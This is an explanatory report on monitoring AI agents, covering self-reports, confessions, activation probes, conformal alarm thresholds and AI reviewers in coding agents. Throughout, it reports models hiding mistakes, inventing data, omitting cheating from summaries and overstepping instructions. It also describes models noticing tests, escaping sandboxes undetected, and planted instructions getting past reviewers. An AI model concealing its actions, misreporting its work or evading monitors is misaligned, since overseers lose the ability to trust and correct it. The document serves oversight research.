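The trained agents almost never raised a false alarm on harmless runs. They did better than a separate GPT-4.1 monitor that was allowed to flag 5% of harmless runs, which missed 38–46% of the attacks that the agents themselves reported. The monitor did worst when each action looked normal on its own, as when an agent kept choosing expensive flights to favour one company. But it did as well as the agents, or better, when a single action was plainly suspicious, such as downloading malware.

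The report comes during the run, unlike a confession, so the surrounding software could use it to pause the agent, but only if the agent calls the tool. The researchers were trying to build a habit that would be hard to suppress, rather than to make the agent honest in general. Self-reporting and outside monitoring each failed in some adversarial tests, and combining them worked best.

Most of the training and testing used agents that had been told to pursue the secret task. The behavior also carried over to a simulated company where nobody told the agent to misbehave, a case closer to the real concern. But the models were fairly old by 2026, and more capable ones might be better at avoiding the alarm.

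Related methods question the agent after it acts. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a model to admit factual mistakes, then questioned it about hidden objectives in other tasks. The questioning almost perfectly identified which agents had a hidden objective, with an F1 of 0.98. Without the training, the model lied and the F1 was 0. The trained model could still admit the objective when its instructions told it not to.

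To create mistakes for the model to admit, the training also had it give false answers about half the time. Chaurasia, Tan and Li found that this caused more factual mistakes on similar questions. *Split Personality Training* (2026) avoids changing the agent's normal behaviour by putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The software switches the adapter off while the agent works and on for the report.

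### Honesty that changes between training runs

Ordinary training may leave a model's honesty about its failures largely to chance. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) took a small model that had already learned to admit failure and trained it on arithmetic puzzles in 20 runs, rewarding only correct solutions. Across the runs, it solved 34–49% of the puzzles and admitted 26–90% of its failures. The admission rate varied 3.9 times as much as the success rate.

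The admission rate varied from 19% to 85% when the only change was how the software grouped its calculations, which made tiny differences in rounding. In the most extreme case, ten continuations from the same halfway point ended with rates from 11% to 88%.

In the main task, starting a new paragraph, where the model had learned to admit wrong answers, made its admissions more consistent. Telling the model that its answer was wrong didn't have this effect, so the problem wasn't always a lack of information.

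Most of these experiments used models far smaller than those in commercial agents, although reporting also varied widely in a 32-billion-parameter model. A polite phrase with no rule for its use appeared in anywhere from 0% to 90% of answers, depending on the run. When the researchers tied the phrase to a marker in the prompt, 19 of 20 runs still followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. This is somewhat encouraging for confessions, because a direct reward for honest reports might have a similar effect. It would still be sensible to retest self-reporting with every new version of a model, even if its other scores haven't changed.

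### What silence is worth

Several recent models hid misbehaviour in their ordinary answers but revealed it when questioned. In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six incidents in which models had hidden mistakes, made up data or otherwise misbehaved, as Constantin (2026) reports in *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*. One model couldn't find the data it needed, invented plausible historical values and concealed this until someone explicitly asked, according to Li Jia of the Chinese outlet Wallstreetcn. A blog post from Anthropic describes how Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced an important part of a research experiment with zeros, let the run appear successful and disclosed the change only when asked directly.

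Asking a direct question after every task therefore takes little effort and is probably worthwhile, but the answer can depend heavily on the wording. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), models trained on the outputs of other models with hidden quirks confessed at very different rates across three versions of the question. A control model with no implanted quirk also gave a specific, alarming confession that was false, and the question largely determined its details.

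Suppose that one session in 1,000 includes a harmful action, and that the agent reports 90% of these actions but also makes a false confession in 1% of harmless sessions. Only about 8% of its confessions would be true, so someone would have to check them. If the agent confessed nothing, the probability that the session included a harmful action would fall from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 10,000.

That reassurance holds only if the 90% applies to the session in question. If the agent is mistaken about what it did, it doesn't know there is anything to report. If it has a reason to conceal the action, the same goal may cause both the harm and the silence, a common-cause failure. Silence then leaves the probability at about 1 in 1,000, however well the agent reports ordinary mistakes.

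There is evidence that models can leave misconduct out of their reports even when they have already identified it. According to Forkast, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-5.6 Sol often omitted cheating from its summaries for users while calling it cheating in its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. OpenAI's system card for the model describes a related case in which it wrote in a research draft that it had computed and verified an equation, although it knew it hadn't. When challenged, it found that its script had filled in the expected result.

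An overseer who can read the chain of thought may therefore learn more from it than from a summary. Barak and colleagues found that monitors often did worse with confessions than with the chain of thought, although many of those tests measured what had influenced an answer rather than whether the model had done something wrong. Confessions also worked when the model wrote no chain of thought. But confessions have a fixed format and may leave out problems that nobody thought to ask about.

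A self-report is most useful as an extra alarm. If an agent reports that it ran an unauthorised command, the software can pause the agent while someone checks the logs. Checking one specific claim is much easier than searching a whole session for problems. If the agent reports nothing, a separate reviewer should still check the next risky action, in a fresh context and using facts that the agent didn't supply.

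## Alarms built on a model's internal signals

A reviewer that reads only an agent's messages and commands can't see anything the model computed but didn't write down. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's activations, can detect some of this. Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes each token (a word or part of a word). If the probe's score gets too high, the surrounding software can block or stop the agent, whatever the agent reports about itself.

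### A weighted sum and a threshold

A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each activation $x_i$ by a weight $w_i$, adds up the results and a constant $b$, and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

$$p = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_i x_i + b\Big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The software raises an alarm if $p$ exceeds a threshold. For example, suppose a model had only three activations, with values 2, −1 and 0.5, and the probe's weights were 0.8, 0.3 and −0.4, with $b = -0.5$. The total is 0.6, which makes $p$ about 0.65, so with a threshold of 0.9 the software raises no alarm.

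To find the weights, engineers record the activations for many harmful and harmless examples, then adjust the weights until the scores separate the two groups. They can do this without knowing what any activation means, so the probe can pick up an irrelevant difference, for example if all the harmful examples were artificial and all the harmless ones real.

Probes need very little extra compute because they read activations the model has already computed. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate that a probe reading every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running even a small separate model, Gemma 3 4B, takes about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

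Because a probe depends on the agent's own processing, it may miss mistakes the agent hasn't detected. If an agent deletes a live database that it has mistaken for a test copy, its activations may look much like those for a harmless deletion, leaving the probe little to detect. A probe is more promising when the agent has detected that something is wrong and continues anyway.

### Anthropic's filter against jailbreaks

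Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built their probe to stop jailbreaks that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a model's safeguards. The probe has to give a score while the model is still writing, but each training label covers a whole exchange. If two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one later turns harmful, ordinary training would push the score for that paragraph towards 50%, because half the exchanges that contain it are labelled harmful.

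The researchers made two changes. They averaged the weighted sums over 16 tokens, so that a single odd token is unlikely to trigger an alarm. They also weighted the training error at each position $t$ by

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_s e^{\bar z_s}},$$

where $\bar z_t$ is the averaged sum. A position with $\bar z_t = 4$ counts about 3,000 times as much as one with $\bar z_t = -4$. Training therefore concentrates on the passages with the highest scores and mostly ignores harmless openings. It also heavily penalises a confident false alarm, which makes sense because one flag cuts off the rest of the reply.

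The researchers tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break the safeguards, using a threshold that refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The probe nearly matched a classifier based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, though it flagged more harmless scientific requests. The true success rate of attacks may be higher, because the researchers counted a flag at any point as a successful defence, even if some harmful text had already appeared.

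The separate classifiers' scores also agreed more with each other than with the probe's. Averaging the probe with one classifier worked better than averaging two classifiers. So a monitor with different inputs may provide some of the independence that designers often don't get from switching to another language model.

In the production version, the probe reads every exchange and sends the suspicious ones, about 5.5% of traffic, to the Haiku classifier. The software then combines the probe's score with the classifier's. The table compares this system with three earlier ones. A serious vulnerability here is an attack that got reasonably detailed answers to more than five of eight dangerous questions.

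| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack attempts | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for requests and replies | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a larger classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

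The probe system uses about a fortieth as much compute as the single classifier, but its gain in security is less certain. At the oldest system's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 serious vulnerabilities on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The systems also guarded different models, and the questions changed over the course of testing. Still, attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the probe system, and none found a single method that worked on all eight questions.

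The 0.05% figure comes from a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and includes justified refusals, so the false alarm rate can't be much higher.

### Gemini and longer prompts

Google DeepMind also built its probes to detect misuse by users, in this case people seeking help with cyberattacks. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, chose this area partly because it is hard to block harmful requests without also blocking ordinary security work, which can look very similar.

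Their best probes performed about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro acting as classifiers, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. They then combined a probe with Flash. The probe's decision stands if its score is below a low threshold or above a high one, and Flash classifies the prompts in between. When Flash handled 8% of the prompts, the pair had a lower error rate than either alone, though the error bars were wide. Another setting beat Flash at about a fiftieth of its cost. These error rates are a weighted mix of misses and false alarms, with the most weight on false alarms for harmless requests, so they aren't miss rates.

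The main problem was that probes trained on short prompts did badly on long ones. Some designs average the scores over the whole prompt, which dilutes the signal from a short harmful passage. Another common design raised too many false alarms on long texts. New designs that use the highest score, or the highest average over a short window, worked better. Training on long prompts would have given similar results but cost more than ten times as much.

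Engineers can foresee longer prompts and test for them. Kramár and colleagues made much less progress against people who adapt their attacks to the monitor, and they write that their techniques don't significantly reduce the success of such attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed probes of this kind, which is reasonable for a first filter that takes little compute and has other defences behind it.

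### From users' requests to agents' actions

It's unclear how well these results carry over to detecting agents that overstep their instructions. Detailed help with a nerve agent is dangerous in almost any conversation, so engineers can collect examples by topic, but deleting a database is harmful or routine depending on what the user wanted. Training a probe to detect overreach would require examples in which the same kind of action was sometimes authorised and sometimes not, and the model would have to represent the difference internally.

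An agent's session is also much longer than a typical exchange with a chatbot. If a probe raised a false alarm on 0.1% of harmless steps, and the errors were independent, a harmless session of 500 steps would have a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. Designers therefore must specify whether an error rate is per token, per step or per session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), which studies probes on language-model agents, fixes this unit and the threshold in advance. It also compares the probe with a monitor that uses only observable behaviour. This comparison matters because a probe adds little if the logs already contain the same warning.

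### Choosing a threshold with a guarantee

Engineers usually pick an alarm threshold by trying several on test data and keeping the one with the best balance of errors. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold with conformal risk control, which also limits how often the monitor will miss harmful runs in future. It works with any score, including one from a probe.

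In their notation a low score means danger, so a probe's score would have to be reversed. The monitor gives each step $t$ a score $s_t$ and raises an alarm at the first step where $s_t < \lambda$. It misses an unsafe run if every score stays at or above $\lambda$. To set $\lambda$, the engineers need calibration cases, a collection of runs that they already know to be unsafe and didn't use to train the monitor. If there are $n$ of these and the monitor misses $m(\lambda)$ of them, the rule is to choose the smallest $\lambda$ for which

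$$\frac{m(\lambda) + 1}{n + 1} \le \varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the target miss rate. The smallest such threshold raises the fewest alarms while still meeting the target.

With 199 unsafe cases and a target of 5%, the condition becomes $m + 1 \le 10$, so the monitor may miss at most 9.

This follows from ranking the next unsafe run together with the 199 calibration runs by the lowest score each reached, from highest to lowest, assuming no ties. A run's lowest score determines whether the monitor catches it. The threshold lies just above the tenth-highest calibration score, so the monitor misses the new run only if it ranks in the top ten. If the new run is no different in kind from the others, it is equally likely to have any of the 200 ranks, so the probability of a miss is 10/200, or 5%.

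This argument holds however good or bad the scores are. Even a useless score meets the target, because the threshold rises until the monitor flags nearly everything. Schirmer and colleagues found the same trade-off when they monitored models solving mathematics problems. The miss rate stayed within the target, but a low target led to a high false alarm rate, especially for Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right.

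The quality of the score therefore matters a lot. In the same setting, the researchers replaced the separate model that scored each step with an internal signal that takes no extra computation, the probability that the problem-solving model had assigned to its own words. At a false alarm rate of about 30%, the separate model caught over 90% of the wrong solutions, while the internal signal caught only about half. The researchers didn't test probes, which may do better, but the result is a reason not to assume that a signal is informative just because it comes from inside the model.

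Alarms can also come too late for agents. In the experiments that limited false alarms, correct alarms came, on average, about halfway through a solution. An unfinished proof does no harm, but an agent halfway through a task may already have sent an email or deleted a file.

### How many unsafe cases it takes

Even with no misses, the rule requires $1/(n+1) \le \varepsilon$, so a 5% target needs at least 19 unsafe cases, a 1% target needs 99 and a 0.1% target needs 999. Anthropic had 52 real overreaching actions for testing its Claude Code reviewer. With 52 calibration cases, the lowest possible target would be about 1.9%, and only if the monitor caught every one.

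The bound also holds only on average over the calibration sets the engineers might have collected. They have only one set, and it may be unusually easy. With 199 independent calibration cases, the threshold's true miss rate would usually lie between about 2.4% and 8.4%, and would exceed 5% nearly half the time.

Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the miss rate below the target with a chosen level of confidence. For 95% confidence with the same 199 cases, an exact binomial calculation would allow four misses instead of nine, and the slightly more cautious formula in their paper allows three. The stricter version is better if one miss could do serious damage, but it causes more false alarms.

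### Whether future cases resemble the calibration cases

Both versions assume that the calibration cases and future cases come from the same distribution. This assumption is fairly modest in most uses of statistics, but it is doubtful here for several reasons.

Calibration requires examples of serious harm, but developers usually have none from real use before release, so they create artificial ones. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) that one monitor missed between 0.2% and 23% of successful harmful actions, depending on how the test cases were made. The conformal rule can't correct for this because it uses only the calibration cases. If those cases are easier to detect than real harmful actions, the monitor's actual miss rate will be higher than promised, even though the calculation is correct.

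Models may also behave differently in tests. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on AISI's latest findings, in 96% of the runs of one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought.

A model can consider that it might be in a test without changing what it does. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) discusses a more direct measurement, which Anthropic made using tools that read the model's internal state. These readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better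 or worse.

Either way, the calibration cases may be unrepresentative. If a model avoids certain harmful actions when it detects signs of a test, the calibration cases won't include those actions. If a probe's harmful training examples are staged and its harmless ones come from real use, the probe could also partly learn to recognize when the model has detected signs of a test. The probe would then score very well in evaluations but lose that part of its signal in deployment.

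A new version of the model can also invalidate an old calibration. A probe's weights apply to only one model's activations, so engineers have to retrain and recalibrate it for each new model. External monitors can keep running when the model changes, but their old error rates may no longer hold.

AISI's work suggests that this is already happening. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well an overseer can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended. In May 2026, Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to argue in *Loss of Oversight* that oversight was likely to get harder. In December, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make monitoring possible were weakening, some faster than they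 had expected.

One of these properties is a model's need to write out its reasoning. Without written working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested earlier, the limit was about six minutes. The more a model can do without writing, the less a reviewer can learn from its text. In an OpenAI study, *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) also expect chain-of-thought monitoring to get harder as models improve. This strengthens the case for probes, but it isn't evidence that probes can detect the unwritten reasoning.

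AISI also tested whether models could escape a sandbox, an environment that limits what an agent can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest simulated sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without triggering an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. 凤凰网科技 notes that this was a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and that the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. About 16% of all runs ended in an undetected escape.

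The 45% depends both on how often the monitor misses an escape and on how good the model is at escaping, so a more capable model could raise it even if the monitor caught the same share of successful escapes. Even so, the figure is a good reason not to reuse error rates from an older model. The monitor still caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions, and AISI considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or takes a lot of reasoning.

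Developers can check some of this after release. Schirmer and colleagues mention statistical methods, some of which need no labels, for detecting shifts in a system's inputs or error rates. A change in the scores can show that the calibration is out of date, but not how many harmful runs the monitor is now missing. To estimate that, someone would also have to examine a random sample of the sessions that raised no alarm. If serious harm occurs in one session out of 10,000, a sample of 1,000 will probably contain none.

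### Average error and the worst case

The Simplex guarantee covers every command the advanced controller could send, as long as the model of the machine and the other assumptions are correct. A conformal bound limits only the average miss rate over a mixture of unsafe runs, so the monitor can meet the bound and still miss every run that involves one kind of harm.

For example, suppose 190 of the 199 calibration cases involve leaked data and nine involve deleted databases. A monitor that catches every leak but misses every deletion still meets the 5% target. If the next version of the agent leaks nothing but sometimes deletes databases, the miss rate will be 100%. Engineers can set a separate target for each kind of harm, but they need enough cases of each. With only nine deletions, the lowest target they could set for deletions is 10%.

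An average also offers little protection against someone who can choose the cases. A user trying to get past the filter doesn't choose requests at random, and a model with a goal of its own might not choose its actions at random either. The Simplex proof doesn't have this problem, though its assumptions can also fail, as the car on the wet road showed. Engineers can measure a car's brakes before anyone drives it, but they can't collect examples of harmful actions that haven't happened yet.

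Even when the calibration cases are representative, the chance of at least one miss grows with the number of harmful runs. If the monitor has an independent 5% chance of missing each harmful run, and an alarm blocks only that run, the chance of at least one miss in 14 harmful runs is about 51%. Ending the whole deployment at the first alarm keeps the chance at 5% for any number of harmful runs, because one can get through only if the monitor misses the first. But ending a deployment is drastic, so false alarms must be very rare, and a threshold chosen to limit misses doesn't guarantee that.

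## Separate AI reviewers in coding agents

A coding agent may propose hundreds of commands in a session, so ending its deployment at the first alarm would make it nearly useless. The usual safeguard has been to ask the user before each risky step, but people soon stop reading the requests. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of these requests, and in August it put the figure at 97%. Anthropic and OpenAI now let a second language model answer most of them. Anthropic released its version, auto mode, in March 2026, and OpenAI added Auto-review to its coding agent Codex in April.

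### Which actions reach Claude Code's reviewer

Auto mode sorts actions before the reviewer sees any of them. The current documentation, Anthropic's *permission modes*, gives the order:

1. The software applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a prompt. It suspends rules broad enough to let the agent run any code, such as one that allows every Python command.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit those in the working directory, apart from certain protected files.
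3. It sends nearly everything else to the reviewer, including shell commands and network requests.

Anthropic exempts ordinary edits because reviewing them would slow down routine coding, and because users can check them later through version control.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's prose. Anthropic withholds tool results too, because they might contain planted instructions. Anthropic also tried a version that saw only the tool calls. That version missed the fewest overreaching actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

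Tool results can also contain facts that the reviewer needs, so the software now supplies a few of them itself. Before a command that could discard uncommitted work, it checks for such work and gives the reviewer the result. Anthropic explains that the software also checks whether code is about to go to a public or private repository.

The review has two stages. The model first decides whether to block the action, without reasoning. If it decides to block, it reads the same material again and reasons before making a final decision. Because the second stage runs only on flagged actions, it can reverse a block but can't catch an action that the first stage missed. In Anthropic's test on real overreaching actions, the first stage missed 6.6% and the whole process missed 17%, so more than half of the misses were actions that the first stage had correctly flagged and the second had cleared.

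Much of the difficulty is deciding what the user agreed to. Under the current rules, the user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous. For example, "you can force-push" doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a branch's history unless the user also names the branch. The user can also set a limit such as "don't push", but the reviewer rereads the conversation at each check to find it. If the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message, the limit no longer applies. To guarantee a limit, Anthropic recommends a fixed rule.

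### A sandbox first, then a reviewer

Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without approval but can't reach the network. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer checks only the agent's requests to cross the sandbox boundary, for example to contact a website or edit a file elsewhere. Fixed rules can handle some of these requests before they reach the reviewer. Within the company, OpenAI (2026) lets common harmless commands run outside the sandbox without approval and blocks certain websites outright.

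Codex's reviewer sees the user's messages, the agent's visible messages, its tool calls and their results, but not its hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything, though it rarely does. Showing the reviewer tool results, which Anthropic chose not to do, gives it more context but also exposes it to any text that an attacker has planted in them. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's testers found cases in which someone could mislead the reviewer into approving a command.

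Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test both products against planted instructions, using 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None of the attacks succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Almost all of this difference came from the agents rather than the reviewers, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against recent Claude models with no reviewer. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the sandbox and reviewer together reduced the success rate from 19.03% to 5.83%. Anthropic notes that OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time the results came out.

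The developer Simon Willison wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's result. Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that later in August, the researcher Rehberger published an attack that got past auto mode in three or four of five runs, depending on the variant. Those samples are tiny, but they show that zero successes in 720 attempts did not rule out success by an attacker who tries something new.

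### What happens after a refusal

When the reviewer refuses an action, both products block it, tell the agent why, and instruct it to find a safer approach without working around the refusal. Claude Code also blocks the action if the reviewer returns no verdict, which is a sensible default for most commands.

Claude Code goes back to asking the user after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or after ten in the last 50 reviews in that turn. Codex users can approve one retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks the retry too and can refuse it again.

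A limit on refusals matters because an agent that keeps trying gets more chances to find a version that the reviewer misses. Suppose the reviewer has an independent 17% chance of missing each attempt. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is

$$1 - 0.83^3 \approx 43\%,$$

and for ten attempts it is about 84%. Similar attempts probably aren't independent, since a reviewer that recognises one will often recognise the next, so the real increase should be smaller.

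When auto mode came out, Claude Code ended unattended runs that reached the limit. According to the current documentation, Claude now keeps working, though the refused action still doesn't run. This makes false alarms less disruptive on long jobs, but it also removes the limit on attempts when no user is there to step in.

Both products resemble the Simplex architecture up to a point.

| Part of Simplex | Claude Code | Codex |
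|---|---|---|
| Advanced controller | The coding agent | The coding agent |
| Switching rule | Fixed rules, then the reviewer's judgement | Sandbox limits, then the reviewer's judgement |
| Recoverable region | Roughly, edits that version control can undo | Roughly, anything the agent can do in the sandbox |
| Safe controller | None; the agent tries again, and eventually the user decides | None; the agent tries again, and eventually the user takes over |

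The biggest difference is that coding agents have no safe controller to take over. After the reviewer refuses a dangerous command, the agent that proposed it chooses the next action. A blocked deletion can't do any harm, but the agent's next action may be no safer.

The recoverable regions are also only rough equivalents, since version control can't restore work that nobody saved to it, and a sandboxed agent can still delete files in the user's project. The switching rule relies on a language model's judgement, which nobody has verified. Trębacz and colleagues don't expect systems of this kind to provide deterministic guarantees.

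### What the error rates mean in use

How many of a reviewer's blocks are correct depends on how common harmful actions are, as well as on its error rates. If a share $b$ of actions is harmful, the miss rate is $m$ and the false alarm rate is $f$, then the share of blocks that are correct is

$$\frac{b(1-m)}{b(1-m) + (1-b)f}.$$

The table applies Anthropic's March figures, a 17% miss rate and a 0.4% false alarm rate, to 100,000 actions.

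| Harmful actions | Correct blocks | False alarms | Harmful actions missed | Share of blocks that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 830 | 396 | 170 | 68% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 83 | 400 | 17 | 17% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 8 | 400 | 2 | 2% |

The 17% miss rate comes from a small sample of 52 actions, but this hardly affects the last column. If one action in 1,000 were harmful, between 15% and 19% of blocks would be correct for any miss rate in the plausible range of 9% to 30%. The frequency of harmful actions matters far more, and it varies with the work. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of agent and model on infrastructure tasks with vague instructions. The agents overstepped far more often than they finished the task safely, so most blocks on such work would probably be justified.

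Five false alarms in every six blocks are tolerable if the agent only has to retry once after each, but would not be if each one ended the session. False alarms could also lead users to approve items on the list of blocked actions without reading them.

In OpenAI's illustrative snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three. Manual approval would have meant 720 interruptions, 240 times as many, which OpenAI rounds to about 200.

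The reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved. At that rate, it would refuse about 6.5 of 720 harmless requests, so nearly all seven refusals in the snapshot could have been false alarms. Some may still have been right, since users sometimes approve things they shouldn't.

To measure misses, Trębacz and colleagues used existing test sets and synthetic cases, because dangerous actions were rare in the company's own traffic. The reviewer missed 9.7% of overreaching actions and 0.7% of attacks that used planted instructions to run code or steal data. When they included attacks that deleted or altered data, the miss rate for attacks rose to 9.8%, although they considered most of the additional misses too minor to block. On a hard set of longer runs, the reviewer missed 3.9%, with a run counted as caught if it refused any action in the run. The 9.7% is lower than Anthropic's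 17%, but the test cases were so different that the comparison is weak evidence of which reviewer is better.

Anthropic has since changed its reviewer, mainly by giving it more information about the environment. It did so in response to synthetic attacks that Apollo Research, an AI safety company, had inserted into real coding sessions. The miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. This suggests a real improvement, though Anthropic warns against treating 7% as the miss rate in ordinary use.

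### People compared with the reviewer

For its August 2026 study, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work in a test environment. Once in each session, the software replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what the study measured. They blocked 13.6% of the commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

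| | Tester blocked | Tester approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode blocked | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Blocking a command whenever either auto mode or the testers objected would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone. The testers caught only 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, compared with 15% of those it caught. The commands that auto mode missed were probably also harder for people to recognise.

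The testers had less reason to be careful than a developer whose own database is at risk, so 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own work. The study also doesn't compare how often testers and auto mode blocked harmless commands. Fatigue clearly reduced the testers' catch rate, from about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate didn't change.

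Data from real use show a similar pattern. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because a model graded the harm and users chose their own mode. People who approve commands manually may do so because their work is riskier.

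People may not be bad at every kind of approval. Claude Code users reject only 3% of requests for single actions but 39% of the plans that Claude presents, which suggests that they pay much more attention to a few large decisions than to hundreds of small ones. This matters for the limit on refusals, because after three refusals the decision passes to a human, and human approvers did badly in the study. Such requests are rarer and more suspicious than ordinary ones, so users may examine them more carefully, but the study didn't test this. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

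### Misjudging an action and never seeing it

A reviewer can fail by allowing a harmful command it has read, or because the command never reaches it. Using a better model as the reviewer helps only with the first problem.

In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) independently tested auto mode on 128 requests for infrastructure work. Each request had a clear goal but left the permitted targets, the possible damage or the level of risk unclear. Claude Code took 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode let through 81.0% of the harmful ones (95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%). Among the 160 actions that auto mode's reviewer examined, it missed 70.3% of the harmful ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

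These percentages correspond to 142 harmful actions. The reviewer caught 27, misjudged 64 and never saw the other 51, which were edits to files inside the project. If $u$ is the share of harmful actions that never reach the reviewer and $m$ is its miss rate on the rest, the overall miss rate is

$$u + (1-u)m = 0.359 + 0.641 \times 0.703 \approx 0.81.$$

Even a perfect reviewer would have missed 36%. The gap was worst in clean-up tasks, where the overall miss rate reached 92.9%. When the usual command-line tool was unavailable, agents instead edited the files that recorded the system's state, with much the same effect. They could bypass review this way without intending to.

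Ji and colleagues point out that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they chose ambiguous requests on purpose. They also tested the March version of auto mode. But the result shows that the 17% can't be used as a general miss rate, and that the rule exempting project files is based on the assumption that those files can't do much damage, which is usually true of source code but often not of files that control a live system.

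A reviewer may also be unable to tell from a command's text what it will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard command that clears out old build files and rebuilds a program. In one project it deletes only temporary files, but in another the project's own script makes the same command delete the source code as well.

The Caper system takes a snapshot and runs the command in an isolated container with no network. It then gives the reviewer a short report of what changed. If the reviewer approves, the changes stay. If not, Caper restores the snapshot and sends the agent the reason for the rejection.

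Caper was tested on 102 tasks in which a tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file, each paired with a harmless version. In Claude Code, with OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna as the reviewer and the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash as the agent, 62.7% of the dangerous tasks ended in harm under auto mode's ordinary review. Replacing that review with Caper cut the share to 6.9%.

In a separate comparison, the same model blocked 61.8% of the harmless versions when it reviewed only the conversation, but 1.0% with the report of effects, so more caution would not have achieved the same result. The method works well for local files, but a trial run can't undo a sent email, and a program could delay its harm until after the trial. The tests did not include an attacker who adapted to the system.

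Codex's sandbox leaves a different gap, because actions that stay inside it don't normally reach the reviewer. A request like the one that deleted PocketOS's database would normally be reviewed, since it has to leave the sandbox to reach the cloud provider. But most of the harmful actions in Wu and colleagues' tests would not, because they damaged files inside the project. OpenAI also keeps logs of what Codex does, and a separate AI agent uses them to investigate when a security tool raises an alert. This can reveal harm inside the sandbox, but only after it has happened.

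Users can also turn off both the sandbox and the reviewer. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on a handful of reports that GPT-5.6 had deleted files unexpectedly. Most often, the agent was running with full access, with the sandbox and Auto-review off, and mistakenly deleted the user's home directory while trying to set up a temporary directory. These cases can't show how well Auto-review judges deletions, because it wasn't running.

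### A reviewer from the same family

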